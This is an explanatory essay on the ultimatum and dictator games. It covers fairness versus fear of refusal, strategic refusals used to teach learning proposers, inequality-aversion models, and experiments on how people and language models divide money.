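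When a person does receive the money, responders may care whether that person is to blame for the offer. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, the beneficiary was the proposer, whom the machine had replaced. In some of Dvorak and colleagues' games, the beneficiary had chosen to let ChatGPT decide. Responders might see a low offer in these cases as an attempt to profit while avoiding responsibility. The beneficiary in Fu and colleagues' experiment may have seemed more like a bystander, so refusing would have seemed to hurt someone who had done nothing wrong.

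This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Ozkes and colleagues found that participants were more willing to give up money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. Proposers give up money by offering more and responders by refusing, so this result doesn't clearly support the greater leniency that Fu and colleagues observed. A better test would keep the game and offers the same and vary only who receives the machine's share and whether that person chose to use it.

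Fu and colleagues also describe a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which participants were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI than similar offers from people, but less likely to refuse offers of more than half. Yet people don't seem to consider it more proper to refuse a machine's low offer. Niszczota and Antoniou asked representative samples totalling 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were. To elicit shared norms, they paid a bonus to participants who gave the most common answer. In one part of the study, a person or a language model acting for a person divided £10, and the recipient could not refuse. Participants still considered an equal split the most appropriate, but they rated eight of the 11 possible divisions as less appropriate when the language model made them.

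In the other part, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in an ultimatum game. For offers of 0 to 4 out of 10, their ratings did not differ significantly between a human proposer and a language model. They rated refusing the language model as more appropriate only when it offered 6 or more, and the difference was 0.12 to 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to 1. So if people do refuse more low offers from machines, the reason probably isn't a norm that such refusals are more acceptable. Distrust or dislike of machines, or anger at the people who use them, would fit these ratings better.

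### When people recognize a new policy

A proposer estimates its acceptance curve from how people respond to an existing way of making offers. If it then uses the curve to make different offers, people may notice the change and respond differently. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another.

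The figures for American students in CORE Econ's table illustrate how much a change in thresholds could cost a proposer. A selfish proposer offers these students 30% of the sum, which 85% accept, and earns 59.5% on average. Suppose a program now makes the offers, and the students resent this enough to raise every threshold by 10 percentage points. Only 65% would then accept 30%, so the proposer would earn 45.5%. Its best offer would now be 40%, which would earn it 51%. The students' average payoff would fall from 25.5% to 19.5% at first, but rise to 34% once the proposer adjusted.

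But if the students get used to low offers and every threshold falls by 10 points, the best offer becomes 20%, which 85% of them now accept. The proposer's average payoff rises to 68% of the sum and the students' falls to 17%. The proposer can't predict from the old curve which of these changes will happen. Experiments with artificial proposers don't settle the question either, because most are too short for people to get used to a new way of making offers.

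A small trial may not help much in predicting when people will refuse the program's offers. Participants see only their own offers and have had little time to compare them with others'. Once the program is in general use, people can learn what it offers others. If it offers one person 10% and a neighbour 40%, the first person can infer that it could have offered more. Falk and Fischbacher's students judged low offers most harshly in that situation. Tailoring offers to individual thresholds could therefore raise the thresholds of the most lenient people, from whom the proposer stood to gain the most.

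People who know the program learns from their answers may also refuse offers they would otherwise accept, to get better ones later.

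## When people refuse in order to teach the proposer

A strategic refusal is turning down an acceptable offer in order to get better ones later. It can't be profitable in a single ultimatum game, but it may be more profitable than accepting if the proposer will base another offer on how people answered the earlier ones.

### When a refusal pays for itself

Refusing an offer of 0.2 costs the responder 0.2. Suppose the refusal leads the proposer to offer 0.3 instead of 0.2 in every later round. The responder then gains 0.1 per round and recovers the loss after two rounds. More generally, if refusing an offer of x raises later offers by g, the responder comes out ahead when more than x/g rounds remain. If each round is followed by another with probability c, the expected number of further rounds is c/(1 − c), so in this example c has to be above two thirds for refusing to pay off on average.

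Someone who dislikes being behind loses less by refusing. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a responder with α = 0.2 would accept an offer of 0.2 in a single game, but values it at only 0.08 because of the gap between the players. The same responder values an offer of 0.3 at 0.22. If refusing raises later offers from 0.2 to 0.3, the responder loses 0.08 now and gains 0.14 in each later round, so one later round is enough to make up the loss.

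An agent that learns from refusals can create a strong incentive to refuse. Katz and Kraus designed their agent to meet a new person each time, but suppose the same person answers every offer. In the example that started at 70 out of 100, the agent's fourth offer was 25. If the person accepts that and every later offer, the next offers are 10 and then 0. If the person refuses it, the agent raises its offer to 36, and its scoring rule keeps it there for five rounds before it tries 21. From the fourth round through the ninth, refusing once earns the person 180, while always accepting earns 35. Refusing 21 would bring the offer back to 36.

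This calculation doesn't limit the responder to a fair share. The agent would rather keep 20 than nothing, so a patient person could go on refusing until it offered 80.

A proposer that reasons about the responder's motives is harder to teach. If both players know which round is the last, and the proposer knows that the responder wants only money, then the last round is an ordinary ultimatum game, and the proposer offers almost nothing whatever happened before. Refusing in the second-to-last round therefore gains the responder nothing, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is a version of the chain-store paradox. Teaching works on a proposer that simply predicts from past responses, or on one that can't be sure whether a refusal reflects a real limit on what the responder will accept.

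### What people do when they know they are training an AI

The most direct evidence on whether people behave this way comes from *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), which reports two online experiments by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. In the first, 213 people each answered 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI system and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and in each round showed them a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 were not told about any training.

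The people training the AI refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group (p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6. Judging from the test statistic, the gap on the low offers was modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation.

These refusals could have been a sensible investment. The researchers paid each participant 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round and promised 15% in the follow-up session. Half of the offers were between $1 and $3, so refusing all of these lowered a participant's average earnings by $1 per round, and their expected payment by 5 cents. If the follow-up also paid for one random round and the AI made all the offers, participants would have recovered this as long as its average offer rose by more than about 33 cents.

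In the second experiment, the researchers told 127 people that they would meet the AI they trained and 107 people that only others would meet it, and used another 101 as a control group. Both training groups refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group (p < 0.001), by 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69). Both also refused more offers of $4, which most people would consider close to fair, than the control group did.

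Treiman and colleagues suggest that people who refused money so that strangers would get better offers may have hoped other participants would do the same for them. But TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a further version of the study in which no participant would ever meet the AI, and the results were much the same. A hope of getting the favour back can't explain the refusals in that version.

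The webcam picture is a possible problem with both experiments. Only the training groups saw it, and it may have made them feel watched, so some of them may have wanted to look principled rather than to teach the AI. The researchers also didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants could have imagined a program that copied their behaviour or one that looked for the lowest offer they would take. And refusing a $3 offer cost a participant at most 15 cents, so people might be less willing to teach when it costs them a day's wages.

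*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their answers to train an AI proposer to be fair, whether or not they could benefit. When the researchers invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their answers, those who had trained the AI earlier kept their changed behaviour.

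Someone who had refused only to get better offers later would have stopped, since there was nothing left to gain. Treiman and colleagues think the behaviour had become a habit. Participants may also have changed their minds about what was acceptable, as people in the vicarious-learning experiment became stricter after deciding for somebody else. In either case, if a proposer tells people it is learning from them, they may still hold out for higher offers after it stops learning.

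A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gave people a financial reason to accept low offers. The AI they were training would respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants learned that it would answer their own proposals in a follow-up session, and others that it would answer other people's. Suppose a participant in the first group is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting earns $2 now and may teach the AI to accept $2, which would let the participant keep $8 when proposing to it later. Refusing gives up the $2 and may teach the AI to refuse low offers. Across three experiments, participants still refused unfair offers.

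The researchers conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on working out what would earn them money. That seems right about money, although a person could also decide after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers. Kool had explained the first result as an investment, in which people realize "it's worth it to give up a little bit of money now". After the five experiments he was more cautious and told WashU that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants for their reasons.

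People become stricter when they know an AI is learning from them, but the evidence that they do it for profit is weak. If they have other motives, their behaviour is harder for a selfish proposer to manage. The proposer could discourage people who refuse in order to get better offers later by making sure they never profit from it, but those who refuse on principle or out of habit may continue anyway.

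### Setting prices for a buyer who knows the seller is learning

Advertisers and other businesses that buy the same thing repeatedly are more likely to calculate whether refusing now will save them money later. Suppose a buyer values an item at $10 and can buy one in each of ten rounds. The seller starts at $8, cuts the price by $1 after each refusal, and holds it there once the buyer accepts. The table shows what happens if the buyer refuses the first several offers and then buys in every remaining round.

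| Refusals | Final price | Items bought | Buyer's total gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8 | 10 | $20 | $80 |
| 2 | $6 | 8 | $32 | $48 |
| 4 | $4 | 6 | $36 | $24 |
| 6 | $2 | 4 | $32 | $8 |

The buyer does best by refusing four times, even though every price is below what the item is worth to them. The seller concludes that the buyer won't pay more than $4 and loses 70% of the revenue it could have had. If the buyer had only two chances to buy, they would accept $8 immediately.

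Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) analysed this problem in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, with online advertising in mind. They measured the seller's loss as the gap between its revenue and what it would earn from a truthful buyer, who accepts every price below their value. If the buyer cares as much about later purchases as about the current one, this loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever learning rule the seller uses. If the buyer is impatient and cares less about later purchases, some rules bring the average loss per round toward zero. An advertiser who wants to reach customers today is impatient, because each refusal delays the advertisement.

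Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) later improved the seller's position by having the seller repeat a refused price several times before lowering it, so a buyer who holds out misses more purchases. If the seller in the example offers $8 four times before going down to $7, a buyer who waits for the lower price can buy only six items, for a total gain of $18. Buying at $8 from the start gains $20, so the buyer no longer has a reason to pretend.

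The repetition also hurts buyers who aren't pretending. Someone who can't pay more than $7.50 has to wait through the same four rounds, and the seller earns nothing from them in the meantime. A proposer in the ultimatum game would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because a person who refuses 20% out of anger is unlikely to accept it when the proposer offers it three more times.

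### How a strict reputation earns better offers

Refusing an offer can earn a responder better offers later, even if they never meet the same proposer again, as long as other proposers find out. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, modelled a population in which each player has a fixed offer and a fixed minimum they will accept, and strategies that earn more become more common. Low offers and low minimums evolved when proposers knew nothing about responders, but fair ones evolved when proposers could sometimes learn what a responder had accepted before.

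A simplified version shows why information matters. Suppose lenient responders accept any offer of at least 0.2, and strict ones accept only offers of at least 0.5. A fraction w of proposers know which kind they are facing and offer the minimum that person will accept, while the rest offer everyone 0.2. Lenient responders always get 0.2. Strict responders get 0.5 from informed proposers and nothing from the others, so they earn 0.5w on average, which is more than 0.2 if w is above 0.4.

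An agent that predicts thresholds perfectly corresponds to w = 1. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) makes this assumption in a model of mixed populations, where AI proposers know in advance what each receiver intends to do and humans copy the strategies that succeed. If people can change their thresholds, perfect prediction gives lenient people the strongest reason to become strict. They have this reason only if their own refusals affect the prediction, so someone whose offer depends on their age and postcode can't improve it by refusing.

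Responders can also teach proposers without meaning to. In *Learning to be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) modelled proposers and responders who gradually learn which choices pay, with some random variation. They found that offers can remain well above the minimum if responders' behaviour is noisier than proposers'. Proposers have much more reason to learn quickly, because a refusal costs them most of the sum. Responders who refuse low offers lose little, and only when someone makes such an offer.

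Proposers can have a much stronger incentive to stop making low offers than responders have to start accepting them. Suppose everyone accepts 40%, half of responders refuse 10%, and one offer in 50 is as low as 10%. A proposer who offers 10% earns an average of 45% of the pot, instead of the 60% they would keep by offering 40%, so they lose 15% of the pot. A responder who refuses 10% loses that amount in only one round out of 50, or an average of 0.2% of the pot per round. The proposer's incentive is therefore 75 times the responder's. But an automated proposer that often tests low offers would reduce this difference, because responders would lose more by refusing and would learn faster to accept.

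More recent models use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, for both sides. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), each player keeps two tables of estimated values, one for proposing and one for responding. After each action, Q-learning revises the estimate for that action as follows:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (reward + g × best estimate for the next situation)

According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), fairness emerges between two such players when a is small, meaning that past experience counts for a lot, and g is large, meaning that future rewards do. This agrees with the simple arithmetic, in which refusing can benefit only someone who cares about later rounds. However, these players are simulated and have no sense of fairness or anger that might make them refuse when it doesn't benefit them.

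### Why one refusal rarely changes much

A person who meets an agent once gains nothing from teaching it, and a person who is one of millions gains very little. In CORE Econ's table, a selfish proposer does best by offering the American students 30%, which 85% of them accept. To teach the proposer to offer 40% instead, the students would have to reduce that acceptance rate to about 77%, which means about 79 out of 1,000 refusing an offer they would otherwise take.

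Together, the students would gain more than they gave up. The 79 refusals cost 30% of the sum each, or about 24 times the full sum in total. Once the proposer offers 40%, the students' average payoff rises from 25.5% to 36% of the sum, a total gain of 105 times the full sum in each round. But each of the 79 would do better by accepting and leaving the others to refuse. If only 60 people refuse, the offer stays at 30% and they get nothing in return for the money they gave up.

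People have a stronger incentive to refuse in order to teach the agent when it sets each person's offers from that person's own answers. A person can then influence their offers without anyone else refusing, and they get the whole benefit. An agent that pools everyone's answers is hard for any one person to influence.

All of this assumes that people know the agent is learning. Treiman, Ho and Kool reminded their participants of this in every round, but a job applicant or a customer may not know that their answer will affect the next offer. The agent still records their refusals, but these people have no reason to refuse anything they would ordinarily accept.

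People who do know can solve part of the problem by acting together. In a strike, workers give up pay that each would accept individually in order to get a better offer for everyone, and a union helps stop them from leaving the sacrifice to others. Software that answers offers on behalf of many people could similarly hold to the same minimum for all of them, so that a proposer would have to meet it or make no deals with any of them. A LessWrong post, *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, recommends such a policy for AIs that bargain with each other, with each AI refusing unfair deals even when accepting would leave it better off.

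## Fear of refusal and the motive to be fair

A proposer who offers half the money may have a fairness motive, which is a preference for a fair division even when the responder can't refuse. Or the offer may be strategic fairness, made only because the proposer expects the responder to refuse a lower one. Many people are probably influenced by both, and a single offer, such as the Kenyan farmers' 40%, is weak evidence of how much each matters.

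### A proposer who dislikes being ahead

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the fairness motive is β, the weight that people put on having more than the other person. A proposer whose offer of x is accepted keeps 1 − x and, as long as x is no more than one half, is ahead by 1 − 2x. The deal is therefore worth

(1 − x) − β(1 − 2x) = (1 − β) − (1 − 2β)x.

A refusal is worth 0, so the proposer's expected utility is

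F(x) × [(1 − β) − (1 − 2β)x].

With β = 0 this is the selfish proposer's formula, (1 − x)F(x). With β = 0.25 the part in brackets becomes 0.75 − 0.5x, so giving away a dollar lowers the proposer's utility by only 50 cents' worth. The proposer loses the dollar, but the gap between the players shrinks by two dollars, which is worth 50 cents to the proposer.

Take the acceptance curve F(x) = √(2x) for offers up to one half. Everyone accepts half, about 82% accept a third, and 50% accept an eighth. On this curve F(x)/f(x) equals 2x, and the best offer satisfies

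(1 − β) − (1 − 2β)x = 2(1 − 2β)x, or x = (1 − β) / (3(1 − 2β)),

until it reaches one half. A selfish proposer offers one third. With β = 0.1 the best offer is 37.5%, and with β = 0.25 it is one half. Proposers with a larger β also stop at half, because beyond that point they would be behind.

But a selfish proposer also offers half if thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, as in the earlier example. An observer therefore can't infer anything about β from an offer of half without knowing how the proposer expects people to respond.

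If the responder cannot refuse, F(x) is always 1 and only the part in brackets remains. When β is below 0.5, that part falls as x rises, so the proposer gives nothing. When β is above 0.5, it rises with x, so the proposer gives half whether or not the responder can refuse. The proposer with β = 0.25 offers half when the responder can refuse and gives nothing otherwise. This proposer dislikes being ahead in both cases, but not enough to give up money for an equal split when refusal is impossible.

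A mild fairness motive also has no effect on a proposer who knows the responder's threshold exactly. If the threshold is 20%, proposers with β = 0 and β = 0.25 both offer 20%, because that is enough to get a deal and both would rather keep the rest. The mild motive raises offers only when the proposer is unsure what the responder will accept, so more accurate prediction can remove its effect.

### Taking away the right to refuse

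The dictator game is an ultimatum game in which the recipient cannot refuse. One player, the dictator, divides the money, and the other gets what is left. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994), compared the two games with sums of $5 and $10. Proposers sat in one room and recipients in another, and each person played once with an anonymous partner.

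*Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that in the $10 dictator game, 79% of people gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. In the ultimatum game, the average offer was $4.67, and responders refused about 4% of offers. Offers differed significantly between the two games when the researchers paid people for the result, and Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

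Averages from many experiments show the same pattern, with dictators giving about 28% and proposers in ultimatum games offering a little over 40%. Subtracting the first figure from the second can misjudge how much of an offer comes from fear and how much from fairness. The proposer with β = 0.25 offers 50% in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game, so the subtraction would attribute the whole offer to fear. Yet a selfish proposer facing the same responders would have offered only 33%, and the other 17 points come from disliking being ahead.

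The linear model also predicts that every dictator will give either nothing or half (apart from those with β exactly 0.5, who don't mind what they give). In the $10 game, about 59% of dictators did neither. A model can explain their gifts if the dislike of inequality grows faster than the gap between the two shares. If a dictator who gives a share x has utility (1 − x) − g(1 − 2x)², the best gift is 1/2 − 1/(8g), which is 30% when g = 0.625. This dictator will give up money to narrow a large gap but not a small one.

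Dictators might also give because they don't want the experimenter to think they're greedy. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tested this in 1994 by having dictators fill an envelope in private with a mix of dollar bills and blank slips of paper, so that nobody could tell who had given what. Two thirds of them gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. This suggests that much of the giving in other experiments was meant to avoid looking greedy.

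Bolton's group then ran their own version and found that letting dictators choose anonymously did not reduce giving. When the experimenter could see each choice, about 56% gave nothing and 15% gave half. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the written instructions explain why results differ between laboratories. Forsythe's instructions, for instance, told people that the money had been "provisionally allocated" to each pair, which may have made it seem partly the recipient's. If the wording matters this much, the 28% average can't measure a fixed amount of fairness that people bring to the laboratory.

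In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an unequal division loses their share, but the proposer keeps theirs. Bolton and Zwick (1995) had proposers choose between splitting $4 equally and a division that favoured the proposer, ranging from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and 20 cents. In the last five of ten rounds, every proposer chose the unequal division and every responder accepted it. When a refusal cost both players their money, only 30% of games ended this way. The figure rose to 46% when the experimenter couldn't observe the choices, so the threat of punishment mattered far more than being watched.

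A choice between two extremes can hide a fairness motive, which may be why these proposers seemed to have almost none. Bolton and colleagues gave some dictators a range of divisions of $10 and others only a choice between giving $5 and giving nothing. The share who gave nothing was 56% in the first group and 93% in the second. People who would have given $2 or $3 apparently preferred giving too little to giving too much.

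Playing several rounds can also hide generosity. Other dictators divided $1 with each of ten people instead of $10 with one. They gave about as much in total, but 13 of the 25 who could choose from a range of gifts gave different amounts to different people, in no obvious pattern. Impunity proposers who always took the larger share would still have left an average of 25% of the money over their ten rounds. Bolton and colleagues point out that this may have been as much as the proposers wanted to give in the whole session.

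### Hiding the size of the sum

A responder who is offered $3 without knowing whether the proposer has $6 or $30 can't tell whether the offer is fair. A proposer who only wants to avoid refusal can therefore offer less, while one who wants a fair division has no reason to change the offer.

Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, tested this with Harvard students who divided $10. The average offer was $4.50 when responders knew the size of the sum and $3.57 when they didn't. In two other groups, proposers made their offers as percentages, so a responder who didn't know the sum could still see how it was divided. In those groups, hiding the sum lowered the average offer by only 28 cents. Proposers seem to have worried mainly about whether the responder could compare the two shares. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, also found that offers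 were higher and refusals more common when responders knew the size of the sum.

The chip experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser separates the two motives in a similar way. When each chip is worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, a proposer who wants equal earnings must offer 75 of the 100 chips. An offer of 50 looks equal to a responder who doesn't know what the chips are worth to the proposer, but it leaves the proposer with three quarters of the money.

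The 93-cent drop in Croson's experiment is good evidence that some of the original $4.50 offer was strategic. But the remaining $3.57 doesn't measure the fairness motive, because responders can still refuse. They may guess that the sum is about $10, or feel that $1 isn't worth accepting, and a selfish proposer has to allow for this.

The size of the drop also doesn't show how selfish a proposer is. Suppose hiding the sum makes people more lenient, so that the acceptance curve changes from √(2x) to the fourth root of 2x. The acceptance rate for an offer of 10% then rises from 45% to 67%. The selfish proposer lowers the offer from 33% to 20%, and the proposer with β = 0.25 lowers it from 50% to 30%. Both cut their offers by 40%, but the proposer with β = 0.25 offers more than the best selfish offer in both situations. An experimenter can see this difference only by estimating the acceptance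 curve.

### Weakening refusal by degrees

An experimenter can also leave refusal in the game but let both players keep a fraction, k, of the proposed amounts when the responder refuses. With k = 0 this is the ultimatum game, and with k = 1 it is the dictator game. If k is one half and the responder refuses a division of $8 and $2, the players get $4 and $1.

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the responder's threshold stays the same for any k below 1. A division that the responder considers worse than nothing is still bad at half the size, but only half as bad, so it is still worth refusing. The proposer, however, now gets something from a refusal, and the expected utility becomes

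[F(x) + k(1 − F(x))] × [(1 − β) − (1 − 2β)x].

The table shows the best offers when the acceptance curve is again √(2x).

| Fraction both keep after a refusal | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ultimatum game) | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 15% | 26% | 50% |
| 75% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 100% (dictator game) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The difference between the first two proposers is largest when refusal has its full effect and disappears when refusal has no effect, as in the dictator game. That game therefore identifies people with a strong fairness motive but is the worst of these games for detecting a mild one. To detect a mild motive, the experimenter should keep the right of refusal, measure the acceptance curve, and check whether the proposer offers more than a selfish person with the same beliefs would.

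Distinguishing fear of refusal from a motive to be fair requires asking proposers what they expect, since someone who overestimates the risk of refusal will look fair-minded. Real thresholds may also change with k. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, far fewer people refused an 8/2 split when doing so took only 2 units from the proposer, which would give a selfish proposer even more reason to lower the offer.

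### Language models in the same games

Researchers can run these tests on a language model thousands of times and change its internal activity to see how its offers change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, divide 100 units of money as a dictator. With a neutral prompt, it gave away 46.4% on average, far more than people do. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish.

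The researchers then looked for the internal differences behind these choices. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They compared the activity under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts and kept the features that differed in the same direction across several wordings. Swapping one group of these features from their generous values to their selfish ones lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 points for a similar number of other, randomly chosen features.

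They also combined the differences into a single adjustment, called a steering vector, and applied it under a neutral prompt. Steering the model toward generosity raised its offers in the ultimatum game, and steering it toward selfishness lowered them. Its answers to three short arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment wasn't just making all its numbers larger or smaller.

This suggests that Llama's ultimatum offers don't come only from predicting refusals, since an adjustment derived from a game without refusals changes them. But the generous direction also raised the smallest offer that Llama would accept as a responder. A more generous model would presumably accept less, so the adjustment may strengthen a preference for equal splits rather than concern for the other player. It might also change Llama's predictions. If Llama predicts that responders will refuse the same offers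 it would, raising its own minimum would give it a strategic reason to offer more.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten language models in both games, with sums from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees and 150 answers for each combination of conditions. People who had played the ultimatum game in Indian villages with nearly the same instructions offered 19% of the sum on average.

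| Language model | Average ultimatum offer | Gave less when the other player couldn't refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No, gave more |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No, gave more |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No, gave more |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No, gave more |
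| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No, gave more |

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the purely selfish proposer. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its written reasoning in the ultimatum game was about how little it could offer without risking a refusal. But it predicted refusals poorly. Its most common offer was a single rupee, which many people would refuse.

The five models that gave more as dictators are harder to explain. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the possibility of refusal can only raise an offer, whatever the value of β, because it adds a reason to give more and removes none. These models' behaviour therefore fits neither fear of refusal nor a stable fairness motive. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models failed to understand the difference between the games.

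The wording of the prompts may also be responsible. Both stated that the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most, but the ultimatum prompt also included a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything. A model that believed this would have had little reason to expect a refusal, and one that tends to follow suggestions would have been pushed more strongly toward a low offer. The prompts also told the models to respond as if they were human, so some of the generosity may be a portrayal of how people behave. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

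### When the stated reason is fear

Some language models offer more than half, which is rare among people. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models as proposers with sums from $10 to $10,000. The average offer ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for the smallest Llama model, and Mistral 7B averaged 62%.

The models also had to explain their offers, and their explanations for the most generous offers were mainly about avoiding refusal. Many mentioned fairness, but usually as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case, Mistral advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, so that the person would be more certain of getting something.

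Fear of refusal could fully explain these offers only if the models were badly mistaken about what people refuse. Nearly everyone accepts half, so a proposer who offers 90% gives up $4 of every $10 while barely reducing the risk of refusal. A dislike of being ahead can't justify the offer either, since it leaves the proposer far behind. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much each model gave up compared with offering exactly what the responder would accept. For an AI responder, they used the same model's stated minimum. The larger Llama model, playing for itself against another AI, gave up about 96% of what it could have kept.

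The same model offered far less when it was advising a person than when it was playing for itself. With $10 at stake, its estimated offer in the researchers' regression fell from about 92% to 20%. A person might well be generous with their own money and careful with somebody else's, but a language model has no use for the money in either case, so it is unclear what can be inferred about its preferences from the 92% offer.

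GPT-5 mini had the opposite problem. When it advised one person bargaining with another, it recommended offering about 3.5% of $10, according to the regression. It often reasoned that a rational responder would accept any positive amount. Like DeepSeek-R1, it behaved much like the selfish proposer in standard theory and would have earned very little from real people.

Araujo and Uhlig warn that the models' explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its offer. Some described the ultimatum game as zero-sum, although a refusal costs both players money, and others recommended strategies for repeated games when there was only one round. A model can produce a strategic-sounding reason for an offer it would have made anyway. A better test of the stated reason is to change the risk of refusal and see whether the offer changes.

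Telling a model to think about the other player doesn't seem to settle its motives either. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 simulated games between language models told to be greedy, fair or selfless. Some models first had to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10, so an early refusal cost them nothing.

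Pairs of fair players always reached a deal. Greedy and selfless players nearly always chose a strategy that matched their instructions, but the divisions they proposed or accepted were less extreme than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had moderated the models. They also report that reasoning about the other player brought the models closer to human norms, but most of this effect disappeared when they accounted for the games not being independent of one another. The effects of the assigned personalities mostly remained, so in these games they were more reliable than the effects of reasoning about the other player.

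### Motive, imitation or a famous game

A language model that gives away 46% might have something like a fairness motive, be imitating what people write about sharing, or be repeating a well-known answer to a game it recognizes. Recognition is a serious possibility because the ultimatum and dictator games appear in many papers and textbooks.

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning. The researchers added a third turn, which let the second player make a counteroffer and gave the first player the final decision. This effectively reversed the roles, but GPT-4 only partly adapted its strategy. GPT-4 is very old now, but the memorized threshold that researchers reported in 2026 looks like the same kind of mistake.

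Araujo and Uhlig think copying from the experimental literature played little or no role in their results, because the models' explanations gave little sign of it. This is weak evidence, since a model could have learned that people usually offer 40 or 50% without mentioning its source. The variation in the offers is better evidence, because a model that only repeated the textbook answer would not offer 92% in one situation and 20% in another.

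The steering results also count against pure recognition. An adjustment derived from the dictator game changed Llama's behaviour in several other games, including one where it chose how much to invest with another player. It invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% when steered in the generous direction and 2.8% when steered in the selfish direction. This transfer between games would be unexpected if Llama had only memorized a separate answer for each one. But these are all standard laboratory games, and a model could have learned a general association between such games and words like "generous".

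A motive can be real even if it was learned by imitation. Children learn to share partly by copying others, and we don't usually conclude that an adult who shares has no real preference for sharing. For a language model, it is more useful to ask whether the tendency is stable. A model with a fairness motive in any practical sense should keep choosing fair divisions when the other side can't refuse, when the situation doesn't look like an experiment, and when being fair means giving up more. By this standard, the evidence is not encouraging. A single word in the prompt cut Llama's giving by more than half, and five of the models Polachek and colleagues tested became less generous when the other player gained the power to refuse.

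### Does the motive matter if the offers are the same?

Someone who only cares how responders are treated might not mind why a proposer makes good offers. The argument has three premises:

1. What matters to responders is how much they get.
2. A selfish proposer that predicts refusals well makes the same offers as a proposer who wants to be fair.
3. If two proposers treat responders equally well, there is no reason to prefer one of them.

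It follows that we have no reason to prefer a proposer with a fairness motive, or to spend anything on giving an agent one.

The first premise is questionable because responders also care about the proposer's intentions. But a defender of the argument can reply that an agent's motives make no practical difference to someone who never learns about them. The third premise seems reasonable if "equally well" covers future encounters.

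The second premise is the weak one. It is roughly true for the Kenyan farmers, to whom a selfish proposer would offer 40%, but false for the eight populations in which the best selfish offer was 10%. Better prediction also makes it less true. In the example with evenly spread thresholds, a selfish proposer who knows each person's threshold offers half as much on average, while a proposer with β above 0.5 still offers an even split.

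The offers also separate when refusing becomes expensive. Take a responder with α = 1, whose threshold is one third of the sum, and suppose that refusing now costs this person an extra amount c, as it might for a worker who would have to spend weeks looking for another job. Refusing leaves the responder with −c and behind the proposer by c, which is worth −2c. Accepting an offer of x is worth 3x − 1. The threshold is therefore

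x = (1 − 2c) / 3.

If the sum is $10, the threshold falls from $3.33 to $1.67 when refusing costs $2.50, and to zero when it costs $5. A selfish proposer who knows this lowers the offer each time, although the work and the money have not changed, but the proposer with β above 0.5 keeps offering $5.

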